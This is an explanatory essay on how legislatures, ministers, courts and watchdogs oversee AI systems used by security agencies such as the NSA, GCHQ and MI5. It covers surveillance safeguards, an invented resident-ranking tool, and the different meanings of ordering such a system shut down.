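# Democratic control over AI systems used by security agencies, including the power to shut them down

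## Security agencies, their AI systems and the bodies that oversee them

Security agencies are the state bodies that gather intelligence or act in secret against threats such as terrorism, espionage and cyberattack. Some intercept communications, as the National Security Agency (NSA) does in the United States and GCHQ does in the United Kingdom. Others, such as Britain's MI5, work mainly within their own country against people they suspect of spying or plotting violence. In a democracy, these agencies act under statute, and several outside bodies have a legal duty to examine them. All three agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), which includes software that learns to find patterns in data and, more recently, large language models, which can read, write and operate other software. Whether voters and their representatives can oversee these systems and have them stopped depends first on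 what the systems do, who runs them and who has a right to inspect them.

### What the agencies use AI for

Security agencies acknowledge sorting and translating more openly than any other use of AI. An agency that intercepts communications collects far more than its staff can read or listen to. In late 2022 Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, introduced a translation tool that covers more than 100 languages, according to Horsley (2024) in *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation*, a survey by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" the tasks that take days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Sorting affects whose messages a person reads. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence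 and UK National Security*, a study that GCHQ commissioned, thought software could protect privacy by reducing the personal material that staff see, or harm it by letting an agency process material it would otherwise have left alone.

Agencies also use AI to rank people or events for attention. At MI5 it helps analysts assess whether someone who watches violent extremist videos is at risk of radicalisation and of committing a terrorist act. The FBI reportedly runs language software over summaries of calls to its tip lines, to catch anything important that the call taker missed. Mistakes here do more harm than a garbled translation, because a wrong score can draw an innocent person into an investigation or leave a dangerous one out. Horsley gives no error rate for either system. In 2020 Babuta and colleagues expected predictions of individual behaviour to be of limited value in assessing threats.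 The technology has changed a great deal since then, so their doubt is mainly a reason to ask for figures.

The main public evidence on the use of AI to plan operations comes from a supplier. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stated in February 2026 that the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude extensively, including for operational planning. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has described more modest uses, according to the trade publication CPO Magazine, such as condensing large amounts of information into short reports for analysts and planning logistics. "Planning" can cover many activities, and neither account makes clear how close the software comes to the choice of a target or method.

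The evidence that security agencies use AI in cyber operations is stronger for defence than for attack. GCHQ and its Australian and Canadian counterparts have acknowledged using AI against malicious software, while the evidence for attack comes from press reporting. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the NSA uses Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, for offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the agency to adapt the model, and it is unclear whether they take part in live operations.

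### Who built the system, and what it may do unsupervised

The Canadian translation tool was built in-house. An agency that builds its own tool can hold the code, the training data and the records of use, and can alter or delete the tool without asking anyone. An overseer with a right of access has only one organisation to question.

An agency may also run a commercial model on a classified network, a government computer network for secret material that is closed to the public internet and normally to the supplier. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on such networks for the US government. The company knows how it trained the model, while the agency knows what its staff ask the model to do. The company may forbid certain uses in the contract but be unable to check whether the agency complies. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company told a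 federal appeals court it has no view of its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them.

An agent, finally, is a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrow but serious class of agents, those that can start a cyber operation without a human approving the individual engagement as it happens. An agent may be built in-house or run on a commercial model, so this category overlaps with the other two. Agents differ from the other categories in the timing of human review, meaning a person's check of an AI output before anyone acts on it. An analyst can read a translation before anyone uses it. With an agent, someone approves the mission at the start and the system chooses its steps later, possibly too fast for anyone to intervene.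 Malik and colleagues point out that this gap between approval and action lets a commander deny knowing what the system went on to do.

It is not publicly known how common such agents are in security agencies. One of the few independent findings comes from *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley's (2026) review of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies. Horsley found that neither agency had enabled AI to make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. Staff used it to speed up slow work, such as triaging large, disorderly data sets for people to analyse. This is good evidence about two small agencies that, in Horsley's judgement, had moved cautiously, but it does not show how larger agencies such as the NSA use AI.

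### From voters to the system

Democratic control of a security agency depends on a chain of authority. Voters elect a legislature, which passes the laws that set the agency's functions and powers and approves its funding. A minister directs the agency and answers to the legislature for it; in the United States, an elected president and the president's appointees fill that role. The head of the agency, or someone lower down, decides which systems the staff use. Instructions pass down this chain, and reports on how people acted on them should pass back up.

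Ministers and legislators cannot follow secret work closely, so democracies have added oversight bodies. An oversight body is any body that has a legal duty to examine an agency and is not part of it. Here, "watchdog" means an oversight body staffed by appointed officials or judges, rather than a committee of elected members.

An intelligence committee consists of elected members cleared to see secret material, though they do not always have access to information about operations still under way. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can require information from the agencies, and it publishes reports after the prime minister has reviewed them for secrets. Malik and colleagues explain that the US government ordinarily briefs the House and Senate intelligence committees on covert actions, but in extraordinary circumstances it may at first tell only eight senior members of Congress.

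An inspector-general oversees an agency by examining its files and questioning its staff. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security reviews and inquires into the agencies' activities and investigates complaints, according to the *IGIS Annual Report for 2024-25*. In *Work Programme 2026-27*, Horsley (2026) says he assesses whether the agencies act not only lawfully but also in a way New Zealanders would think proper. Inspectors-general usually act by making recommendations, which can embarrass an agency but seldom bind it.

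A judge who approves warrants has a stronger but narrower power, which is to refuse a particular intrusion. A warrant is a legal authorisation for an intrusion, such as an interception, that would otherwise be unlawful. GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI, *Pioneering a New National Security*, explains that in Britain a senior minister authorises an interception and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it, and that it must be both necessary and proportionate to its aim. In New Zealand, as Horsley notes, a warrant for covert surveillance in a private place would authorise the surveillance and "not the use of AI as such", and an agency that tries out a tool on dummy data needs no authorisation. A wiretap can therefore be approved without anyone outside the agency having considered the software that will rank what it picks up.

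The whole legislature votes on the budget. Members can refuse to fund an agency, or fund it on condition that none of the money goes to a named system. They can do this without a finding that anyone broke the law, but they need to know that the system exists.

### Why secrecy breaks the chain

In most areas of government, democratic accountability depends on scrutiny from outsiders. Reporters publish what they find, opposition members ask questions in public, and people harmed by a decision complain or sue. Voters can then judge the government on the result. Secrecy removes most of this scrutiny at once. People who never learn they were under surveillance have no case to bring to court. Legislators without clearance know too little to ask much, and those with clearance cannot tell voters or most of their colleagues what they have heard.

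Overseers are left to rely on the agency's own account. DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises states on governing their security services, warns in *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization* (2024) that the quality of oversight comes to depend "almost entirely" on the services' good will as a result. DCAF adds that overseers get less support than the services do in keeping up with digital technology.

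The CIA spied on Vietnam War protesters inside the United States, in violation of its charter, and the NSA read the international cables of American citizens. Loch Johnson, who worked on the US Senate's investigation of the agencies in 1975 and 1976, recalls this in his introduction to *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, by Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues. Congress tightened the law, but the public learned only through a leak to the press in 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls on a massive scale.

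The chain of control can also break higher up, between an agency and its minister. In March 2024 Horsley reported that New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau had hosted a foreign agency's spying operation for several years without telling its minister. According to the NZ Herald, the bureau did not know whether the system was contributing to military strikes overseas. Nobody further along the chain could have corrected this, because the minister did not know about the operation.

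AI makes oversight harder because, as Horsley observes, it may not be apparent that an AI system informed an agency's analysis or action. An overseer can therefore examine a decision without noticing that AI contributed to it. The public is in a worse position. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, argued in a request for NSA records that people know little about how the agencies' AI affects them, despite the agencies' promises of transparency. In 2026, for example, Americans heard that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos from a report by the news outlet Axios, which cited unnamed sources. Reuters, whose story the Hawaii Tribune-Herald carried as *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), could not immediately verify the report.

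Oversight by senators with security clearance did not give voters a reliable account of what Mythos had done either. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official then told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised security test. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reports both versions.

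### Three meanings of "shutting down"

People who demand that someone be able to shut down an AI system often conflate three different acts. Different people carry out each act, and each leaves different things in place. Any of the three can follow from a stop order, which is a binding instruction to stop using a system, regardless of who gives it.

To an engineer, shutting down an AI system means stopping the running system. Someone ends the process, cancels its passwords and permissions, or cuts its connection to other machines. This may take seconds, but only a person with control of the computers can do it, and on a classified network that normally means the agency's staff or its contractors. The agency keeps its copy of the model and its legal power to use it, so it can start the system again the next day.

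The legislature can also end a programme by refusing to fund it, repealing the legal power behind it, or letting that power lapse under a sunset clause, which sets a date when the power expires unless the legislature renews it. A court may rule the programme unlawful, or a minister may cancel it. These routes are slow, and they only take away the agency's permission to run the programme. The software stays on the agency's machines until someone removes it, and the agency may hold another legal power that covers similar work.

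Withdrawing the model from its user is the newest of the three, and it arose from agencies' reliance on commercial suppliers. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. One of Defense One's two unnamed sources said that some analysts received notice on a Friday; the other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. A withdrawal can therefore take effect quickly inside an intelligence agency while the work continues with an older model or, presumably, a competitor's. The executive made the decision in this case, but a supplier might also withdraw a model for its own reasons, provided that it still controls the computers the model runs on or the agency's access to them.

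A legislature that wins one of these does not necessarily win the others. Legislators who vote to end a programme still depend on someone inside the agency to shut down the AI systems, and a supplier that withdraws its model does not change the agency's legal powers.

### Four positions

People who accept that security agencies should answer to the public still take four broad positions on who should hold these powers. Some think existing watchdogs and general law are enough, because the rules on intrusion apply whatever software an agency uses. Others think the elected government should decide alone, without being bound by a supplier's restrictions. A more demanding view is that the legislature must be told of each serious deployment through a notification duty, which legally requires the executive to inform an oversight body of a decision within a set time. Malik and colleagues propose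 72 hours. The most demanding view is that the public should decide openly, with some uses banned outright and decisions about the rest made in public.

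## Tests of whether control is democratic

Supporters of all four positions can call their preferred arrangement democratic because they judge it by different tests. The shortest test comes from the British Labour politician Tony Benn. In his farewell speech to the House of Commons, which *The Independent* printed as *Parliament must listen to the people outside* (2001), Benn proposed five questions to ask any powerful person: what power they have, where it came from, whose interests it serves, to whom they are accountable, and "how can we get rid of you?" He concluded that people who cannot remove those who govern them do not live in a democratic system.

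Benn's examples of powerful people were Hitler, Stalin and Bill Gates. Gates is the relevant example here because voters cannot remove the head of a software company, and security agencies now rely on such companies for their models. In the same speech, Benn said that the establishment sees Parliament as a means of management, which keeps people from causing trouble, while the people see it as a means of representation. An intelligence committee can serve either purpose. It may reassure the public without representing it if its members can do nothing about the secrets they hear.

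Benn meant his questions for people who hold office, not for software. Voters can remove a minister and still leave in place every tool the minister approved. The questions also work only if someone knows whom to ask. And they don't protect an unpopular minority, because voters who are free to dismiss their government may be content to let it watch that minority.

### An invented ranking tool

To compare the tests, suppose a domestic security agency has software that scores each of two million residents every night, using travel, telephone and police records that the agency holds lawfully. Analysts consider the people with the highest scores for surveillance. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes two uses of AI that this tool combines. One is flagging items for an analyst's attention. The other is behavioural analytics, in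 which software learns patterns from data and looks for people who fit them or stand out.

The minister knows about the tool. Every six months a judge decides whether to renew the warrant for collecting telephone records in bulk, and the agency needs another warrant to put any one person under surveillance. An inspector-general can read the agency's files, question its staff and publish recommendations. The intelligence committee hears once a year about "analytic tools" in general. A tribunal can cancel warrants and order the agency to destroy records if a complaint succeeds.

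The agency's head could answer Benn's first four questions fairly easily, but the fifth is harder. The head could say that the tool gives the agency power to single out residents, that this power comes from statute, that the agency uses it for public safety, and that the agency answers to the minister and the inspector-general.

### Accountability and control

The fourth answer depends heavily on what "accountable" means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a minister, a parliament, a court or an inspector. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

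Publishing information does not satisfy this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. For Bovens, being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if none follow. They can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman with no enforcement power can report to parliament, which can put pressure on the minister.

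By Bovens's standard, the agency is accountable for the ranking tool because its staff must answer to the inspector-general, who judges their answers, and the minister may act on a critical report. But this kind of accountability concerns past conduct and is narrower than control, which means having power over someone, including through orders, laws and money. An agency can therefore account fully for a tool every year and keep using it.

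Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. With the ranking tool, a supplier's engineers may have trained the model, while an official chose the records, a manager set the score that triggers a closer look, and an analyst acted on the result. A forum can address this by treating the whole organisation as the actor, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone. Both remedies give the forum somebody to blame, but neither explains why a particular resident scored highly.

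Bovens distinguished a constitutional standard for judging watchdogs, which is whether an arrangement curbs the abuse of executive power, from a democratic one, which is whether elected bodies can monitor the executive and get it to change course to suit their preferences. He argued that many EU agencies did better on the constitutional standard, because judges, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office watched them while their links to elected bodies remained very indirect. The same is true of an intelligence agency with a diligent inspector-general and a poorly informed parliament.

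### Standards written for intelligence agencies

In *Making Intelligence Accountable*, Hans Born and Ian Leigh (2005) compared the laws of a range of countries and drew up a list of best practice specifically for secret services, while accepting that no single model would suit every state. They wanted to protect the agencies from political abuse without cutting them off from the elected government. They recommended that statute define an agency's powers, that those powers be subject to proportionality, and that people outside the agency check the use of intrusive powers beforehand and afterwards.

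Their demands on behalf of parliament are stronger than what many legislatures have secured. An intelligence committee should be able to start its own investigations and have unrestricted access to all the information it needs. It should make the final decision on what to cut from its public reports, and parliament should settle disputes over access to information. Agencies should spend money only on activities for which the legislature specifically authorised it. A tribunal that upholds a citizen's complaint should be able to make binding orders, including orders to destroy material.

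The ranking tool does not meet this test, because the committee has heard it described only in a general phrase. Even full access would not by itself let the committee stop anything. The tribunal can issue binding orders only after a complaint, and a resident who does not know she has a score has no reason to complain. Legislators could still use the budget to stop the tool if they vote on each activity separately, but if they approve a single sum for "analysis", they fund the tool without noticing it.

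### The Strasbourg safeguards

Born and Leigh could only make recommendations, but the European Court of Human Rights can rule that a European state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its rulings do not bind the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The court's fullest treatment of mass surveillance is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a judgment on complaints that campaigners and journalists brought after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA and GCHQ in 2013.

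The Court divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency intercepts and briefly stores communications, searches them automatically, has analysts examine what the search picks out, and then keeps, uses or shares the results. The intrusion grows with each stage, so the Court required "end-to-end safeguards". Someone must assess at every stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be independently supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

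To decide whether a country meets this standard, the Court examines whether its law clearly defines eight things:

1. the grounds on which an official or judge may authorise bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
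6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the rules on erasure;
7. independent supervision, with powers to deal with breaches;
8. independent review after the event, again with powers to deal with breaches.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain and found three basic faults. A minister had issued the warrants without independent approval. The applications for warrants had not identified the categories of selectors, which are the search terms, such as an email address, that an agency runs against intercepted traffic. Nobody inside the agency had to approve in advance a selector linked to a particular person. The court also found that the rules protected journalists' confidential material too weakly. By then, Parliament had updated the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, as Voorhoof (2021) points out in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*.

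The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Bulgaria under this test. In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), it reviewed surveillance rules in the abstract and found that they lacked minimum safeguards. Two months later, in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), it found a violation after a security agency refused to disclose whether it held intelligence on the applicants.

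Critics think the European Court of Human Rights examines procedure too much and the surveillance itself too little. In a 2021 judgment, it accepted that states may choose to run bulk interception, and that broad grounds for a warrant can be lawful if other safeguards compensate for them. Several judges wrote separately that the Court's assessment "does not go far enough". Another objection, also in a separate opinion, was that the criteria left open which grounds were acceptable, and whether the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone might be one. Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, place the Court's rulings on bulk data within a wider turn to "proceduralism".

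The judgment also does not settle what an agency must justify when an AI tool ranks people. The Court wrote its rules on individual targeting for selectors, which a person chooses and can justify in writing. The ranking tool scores all two million residents, and nobody chooses any of them. The agency might have to justify each name at the top of the ranking, only the categories of data used, or the model as a whole.

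### Necessity and proportionality

Under the Convention, an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society to achieve that aim. An intrusion is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the harm to everyone affected. Reading every message in a city might be the only way to catch one bicycle thief, but it would still be disproportionate.

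Both judgements require figures. Suppose that 200 of the two million residents are plotting violence, and the ranking tool flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 180 plotters and about 20,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is plotting violence. A supplier could truthfully call this tool 99 per cent accurate. The commentators whom Blanchard and Taddeo reviewed were mostly pessimistic about using AI to predict events below the level of whole populations. Models have improved a great deal since, but even if the tool wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, innocent people would outnumber plotters on its list by about eleven to one.

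Whether that is proportionate depends on what happens next, since an analyst's second look at a file does far less harm than months of covert surveillance. The judge in the invented case sees applications about individuals and about telephone records, and may never receive the error rates.

Necessity and proportionality cannot fully settle whether an agency should use a tool. The agency makes the first assessment itself, and the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide latitude in choosing how to protect national security. Legislators may also have good reasons to reject a tool that is both necessary and proportionate, such as not wanting to live in a country that scores its residents.

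### Lawful, but hard to remove

The agency could fix every legal fault by measuring the tool's errors, recording a reason for each person it singles out, and persuading an independent judge that the tool is necessary and proportionate. The tool would then pass the legal test, but Benn's last question, how people can get rid of those who hold power over them, would be no easier to answer.

In its 2021 judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that, where people do not learn afterwards that an agency intercepted their communications, they must be able to complain to a body that can make binding decisions on "the cessation of unlawful interception". This does not give anyone the power to stop a lawful programme that the public would reject. The Court also found that Britain's Interception of Communications Commissioner, a former senior judge, had supervised the agencies effectively,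 although he issued recommendations rather than orders after an inspection. The British complaints tribunal could cancel warrants, but its job was to decide whether the agencies had acted lawfully.

Every democracy formally has an answer to Benn, because a legislature can repeal the law and voters can elect a different government. In practice, legislators and new ministers may not know that there is anything to stop, as New Zealand's minister did not know of the foreign spying operation.

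Conversely, a fully informed majority might vote to keep a tool that singles out a religious minority, and the people it targets would then need a court to protect them. A country needs a legality test as well as Benn's question, because Benn's question cannot guard against that abuse. People disagree about how directly the public must take part, which is the difference between "weak" and "strong" democratic control.

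### The parts of a stop

Benn's last question has five practical parts when applied to an AI system. One is who outside the agency may order the system shut down. That person or body must be able to bind the agency, since a recommendation leaves the decision with the people who want the system. The authority must also cover lawful systems, not only unlawful ones. A minister usually has such authority, but if nobody else does, the public depends entirely on the minister's willingness to use it.

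Whoever holds the power must also first know that the system exists, what it does, whom it affects and who runs it. Overseers may learn this through routine inspections, which scholars call "patrols", or only after a complaint or a leak, which they call "alarms". Routine inspections in Britain were thorough. In 2016 inspectors examined 970 interception warrants, equal to 61 per cent of the number in force at the end of the year, according to figures cited by the European Court of Human Rights. But a warrant file need not mention a ranking tool, so inspectors could read the file without learning that one was in use.

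Speed matters more with software than with older methods. Under the British rules the Court examined, a national security warrant lasted six months before renewal, and an agency had two months to report back on the Commissioner's recommendations. In six months the invented tool would produce more than 360 million scores. A fast stop is also risky, because a mistaken order could leave a real plotter unwatched. A short suspension while someone reviews the evidence would limit both kinds of harm.

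Someone outside the agency then has to verify that the tool has stopped. That person needs access to the logs and enough skill to look for copies and scheduled tasks. The power to order the destruction of records is also important, because analysts may have copied old scores into other files, and those scores could continue to influence surveillance for years.

Finally, the agency may replace the system with an equivalent. If a stop order names a product, the agency can obey it and still buy a competing product, retrain the model, or ask another agency to do the ranking. It might also ask a foreign partner. GCHQ's allies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could see parts of its intercepted material on their own systems, according to the European Court of Human Rights. An effective stop order would therefore describe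 the function, in this case ranking residents for surveillance, and forbid the agency to obtain the same service elsewhere.

The table applies all the tests to the ranking tool as it stood at the start, before the agency made any repairs.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benn's first four questions | Pass | The agency can name its power, its statute, its purpose and its overseers. |
| Bovens's definition of accountability | Pass | The inspector-general can question and judge, and the minister may act on the findings. |
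| Born and Leigh's standards | Partial | A judge and a tribunal have real powers, but the committee lacks full information. |
| European Court of Human Rights safeguards | Unclear | A judge approves the collection of data, but nobody justifies the individual scores. |
| Necessity and proportionality | Unknown | Nobody outside the agency has the error rates. |
| Who may order a stop? | Weak | The minister can. The tribunal can act only on a successful complaint. |
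| What do they know? | Fail for the committee | Its members have heard only of "analytic tools". |
| How fast is it? | Weak | No deadline applies, and the warrant comes up for renewal only every six months. |
| Who verifies it? | Weak | The inspector-general can read files but may be unable to test the software. |
| Can it return? | Yes | No rule prevents the agency from buying a similar tool. |

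## The case that existing watchdogs and general law are enough

The inspector-general in the invented example could read the agency's files and question its staff, but might not have been able to test the ranking software. People who think the existing system is enough would hire a computer scientist for the inspector-general's office rather than pass a new statute on AI. They think the law should govern how the state intrudes on people and leave the choice of tool to the agency.

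### One rule for every tool

On this view, someone whose calls an agency intercepts loses privacy whether a clerk or a language model reads the transcripts, so in either case the agency should have to show that the interception is necessary and proportionate. A statute about AI would also have to define AI. Even experts use numerous definitions, as GCHQ noted in its 2021 paper, and these keep changing. An agency could escape a narrow definition by switching software, but a law on interception would still apply whatever software the agency used.

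According to GCHQ's paper, its staff assess whether it is necessary and proportionate to use operational data to train or test AI software, and make a second assessment when they apply the software to operational data. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads Britain's main watchdog for surveillance, can audit both assessments. GCHQ called the legal framework "internationally acclaimed" and said that independent oversight already covered its use of AI. However, GCHQ was describing its own supervision, and the paper predates the spread of large language models. GCHQ also accepted that its governance would have to grow with the technology.

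The case also depends on watchdogs' access to the agencies. A watchdog that may read any file and question any employee does not need a law that names each new tool, because its inspectors can already examine any tool staff use. The inspectors have security clearance and know how the agency works, which a new AI regulator would take years to learn. They also look at the whole operation, whereas a regulator who examined only the model might approve an accurate system without noticing that analysts were using it for an unlawful purpose.

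### What New Zealand's inspector-general found

The best public test of this position is Horsley's two-part review of AI at the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service and the Government Communications Security Bureau. The first part, a research paper published in August 2024, covered AI rules in New Zealand and abroad and the difficulties overseers could expect. For the second, he examined how the two agencies assess, approve and deploy AI systems, and wrote a classified report. His public summary of June 2026 leaves out technical capabilities and operations.

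New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 does not expressly address AI, so the lawfulness of a tool depends on how the agency uses it. A warrant therefore covers the intrusion and not the software. Horsley's summary contains no proposal to change this rule.

Horsley could use the government's 2025 guidance for public bodies, which emphasises impact assessments, human oversight, good data and audits, as a standard of good practice. The guidance applies to the intelligence agencies too, although secrecy limits how far they can explain their tools to the public. The agencies have not signed the country's Algorithm Charter, which commits departments to consult the people affected and give them a way to challenge decisions. Horsley accepted that the charter suits bodies that work openly, and he found the agencies' policies reasonably close to its principles.

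The watchdog found that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. This counts in favour of the existing system, because he was able to examine classified work and answer a question that matters to voters without an AI statute. He also had the impression that staff understood the need for a person to verify the software's output, but that impression doesn't show how often their review catches mistakes.

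Horsley also found fault with the agencies' guidance on AI. It was scattered across their document systems, and some documents explained the risks poorly. He thought each tool needed one authoritative, current source of information that people could easily find. The agencies had set up an expert group to write an AI risk framework and build a central list of the systems in use, but the framework had not yet appeared. Staff were therefore using AI before their agencies had finished deciding how much risk to accept.

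A supporter of the existing system can fairly answer that Horsley found these faults and the agencies began to correct them without a stop order or a new law. Horsley was more guarded. He was still discussing with the agencies how they would support his continuing oversight of AI, and he thought it critical to build in the procedures while adoption was at an early stage.

Australia's inspector-general had reached a similar conclusion in May 2024, according to Horsley's first paper. The six agencies that the office oversees varied in their use of AI, and none used it to act or decide autonomously. The inquiry raised no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, though it recommended that the agencies make their systems more transparent and easier to audit. Because the agencies were planning to use AI more deeply, the 2024 inquiry is weak evidence about the systems they run today.

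### Inspectors who have to ask

Full access is of little use to inspectors who do not know what to ask for. Horsley reports that a working group of watchdogs from the Five Eyes countries acknowledged this in 2023. Its members could oversee only the tools they knew about, and no rule required agencies to mark intelligence analysis that came from AI. Tools from foreign partners are even harder to oversee, because the agency using them may not understand how they work. The central list that the New Zealand agencies are preparing would answer much of this objection if staff keep it complete.

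Inspectors also depend on honest answers. In Britain, a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts advises the Commissioner and the judicial commissioners who approve warrants. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that the panel has never used its legal power to demand documents and information. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, said that the panel's work depends on trusted relationships with the agencies and that a different arrangement would be "much more bureaucratic and formulaic".

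MI5's record makes it hard to assume that a power goes unused because the agencies cooperate. In June 2025 the BBC reported that the Commissioner's office, IPCO, had changed a report on MI5's handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent because MI5 gave it false information. IPCO told the BBC that MI5 had misled it. In an earlier failure involving its computer systems, MI5 knew as early as 2015 and 2016 of problems with some of the data it had collected, but failed to alert the home secretary or the watchdog. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law by collecting and keeping private data about millions of people.

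Once IPCO knew of the problem, its inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections in 2019, with help from the panel. They could investigate in depth, but by then the breaches had gone on for years. An agency that wasn't candid would have the same opportunity to leave breaches involving an AI system unreported, and a model that staff had trained on unlawfully held data might remain after the data was deleted.

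IPCO publishes failures that embarrass the agencies. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reported one that is closely relevant to software for finding suspects. GCHQ uses communications data for "target discovery", or identifying previously unknown people who may be of intelligence interest. The unusual way one internet application worked made this method unreliable, and GCHQ wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism. Officers stopped five people at ports or airports, detained them, downloaded the contents of their devices and took their biometrics.

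IPCO did not name the application, and nothing in Martin's account indicates that the method used AI. But IPCO did tell the public how an error in an agency's analysis led to people's detention, as supporters of the existing system say a watchdog can. It also concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and that intelligence "can sometimes simply be wrong". Critics of AI ranking would want to know the method's overall error rate, because a few known mistakes do not show how many others went unnoticed.

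### Small offices and fast-moving agencies

A watchdog may have all the legal rights it needs but too few people to use them. IPCO contracts each of its panel's six members for 20 days a year, a total of 120 days, or about half of one full-time job. Calder says she works more than her allotted hours. IPCO oversees more than 600 public authorities, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Britain's three main intelligence agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25.

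The panel is only part of IPCO, which inspected intelligence agencies 38 times in 2023. Panel members join some inspections to help inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the replies. They have also attended AI workshops at GCHQ and developed three levels of AI training for judicial commissioners and IPCO staff. Half the panel comes from the defence industry and the intelligence services, and at least two members had careers at GCHQ. These members know the systems well, but they may share the agencies' assumptions about what is normal.

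The panel's main work on AI is IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions for anyone building or using a model, which it released in April 2025. The questions cover the original idea, development, operation and the use of the results. The framework is meant to establish whether a model is the right tool for the task, and does not replace the legal test of proportionality. It does not represent IPCO's policy, so an agency that skipped the questions would not break any rule.

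The Australian inspector-general's office has adopted AI more slowly than the agencies it inspects. In a May 2026 statement, IGIS (2026) said it did not use AI in its oversight work, citing its small size, limited resources and national security constraints. It had begun limited tests of AI for corporate, policy and legal functions. All its staff had received basic AI training, and it had approved one AI tool on a platform that its parent department supplies.

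Inspectors do not need AI to inspect AI, and it is reasonable for watchdogs that handle secrets to be cautious about adopting it. However, if an agency uses software to sort millions of records and a watchdog reads samples by hand, the samples cover a shrinking share of the agency's work. Software could search an agency's logs for improper use of its databases, but this requires complete logs and people who can tell a real breach from a false alarm. The Five Eyes working group found such people hard to recruit, since many expect higher pay or cannot get clearance.

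Canada's review will be a larger test than New Zealand's. On 27 October 2025 Marie Deschamps, who chairs the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), notified the prime minister and twelve other ministers of a review of AI across the government's national security and intelligence activities. In her letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deschamps noted that NSIRA has a right to all information held by the departments except cabinet confidences. The agency would examine how they define, use and govern AI, and might inspect some technical systems independently. It plans to use the results as a baseline for later reviews.

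NSIRA's page for the review last listed it as "In Progress", and in October 2026 the newest publications on NSIRA's website did not include a report on AI. This is not unusually slow for NSIRA, whose reviews took an average of 16 months in 2024–25, against a target of 12, according to its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026). At that pace the AI review would finish around February 2027. The agencies have not waited for it to finish. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reported that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service would begin piloting AI tools early in 2026 for tasks such as transcription and translation.

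NSIRA must also cut its planned spending by 1.3 million Canadian dollars in 2026–27, rising to 2.7 million in 2028–29, when it expects to have about 12 fewer full-time staff. It had planned for 85 in 2026–27. Its executive director warned that the cuts come as the technical side of intelligence work grows "at great speed". A legislature that wanted to rely on existing watchdogs would have to increase their funding, but Canada is cutting NSIRA's.

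### Data that needs no warrant

A rule about intrusions gives little protection if an agency can buy the same information. Data brokers sell records of where people go, what they read and whom they contact, much of it from ordinary phone apps. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026) describes how journalists showed that anyone could easily buy 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers and intelligence staff. AI makes such data more revealing because it can infer sensitive facts from records that look harmless individually. Agencies can also train models on bought data without looking up any individual, and according to a British government review, this practice will probably grow.

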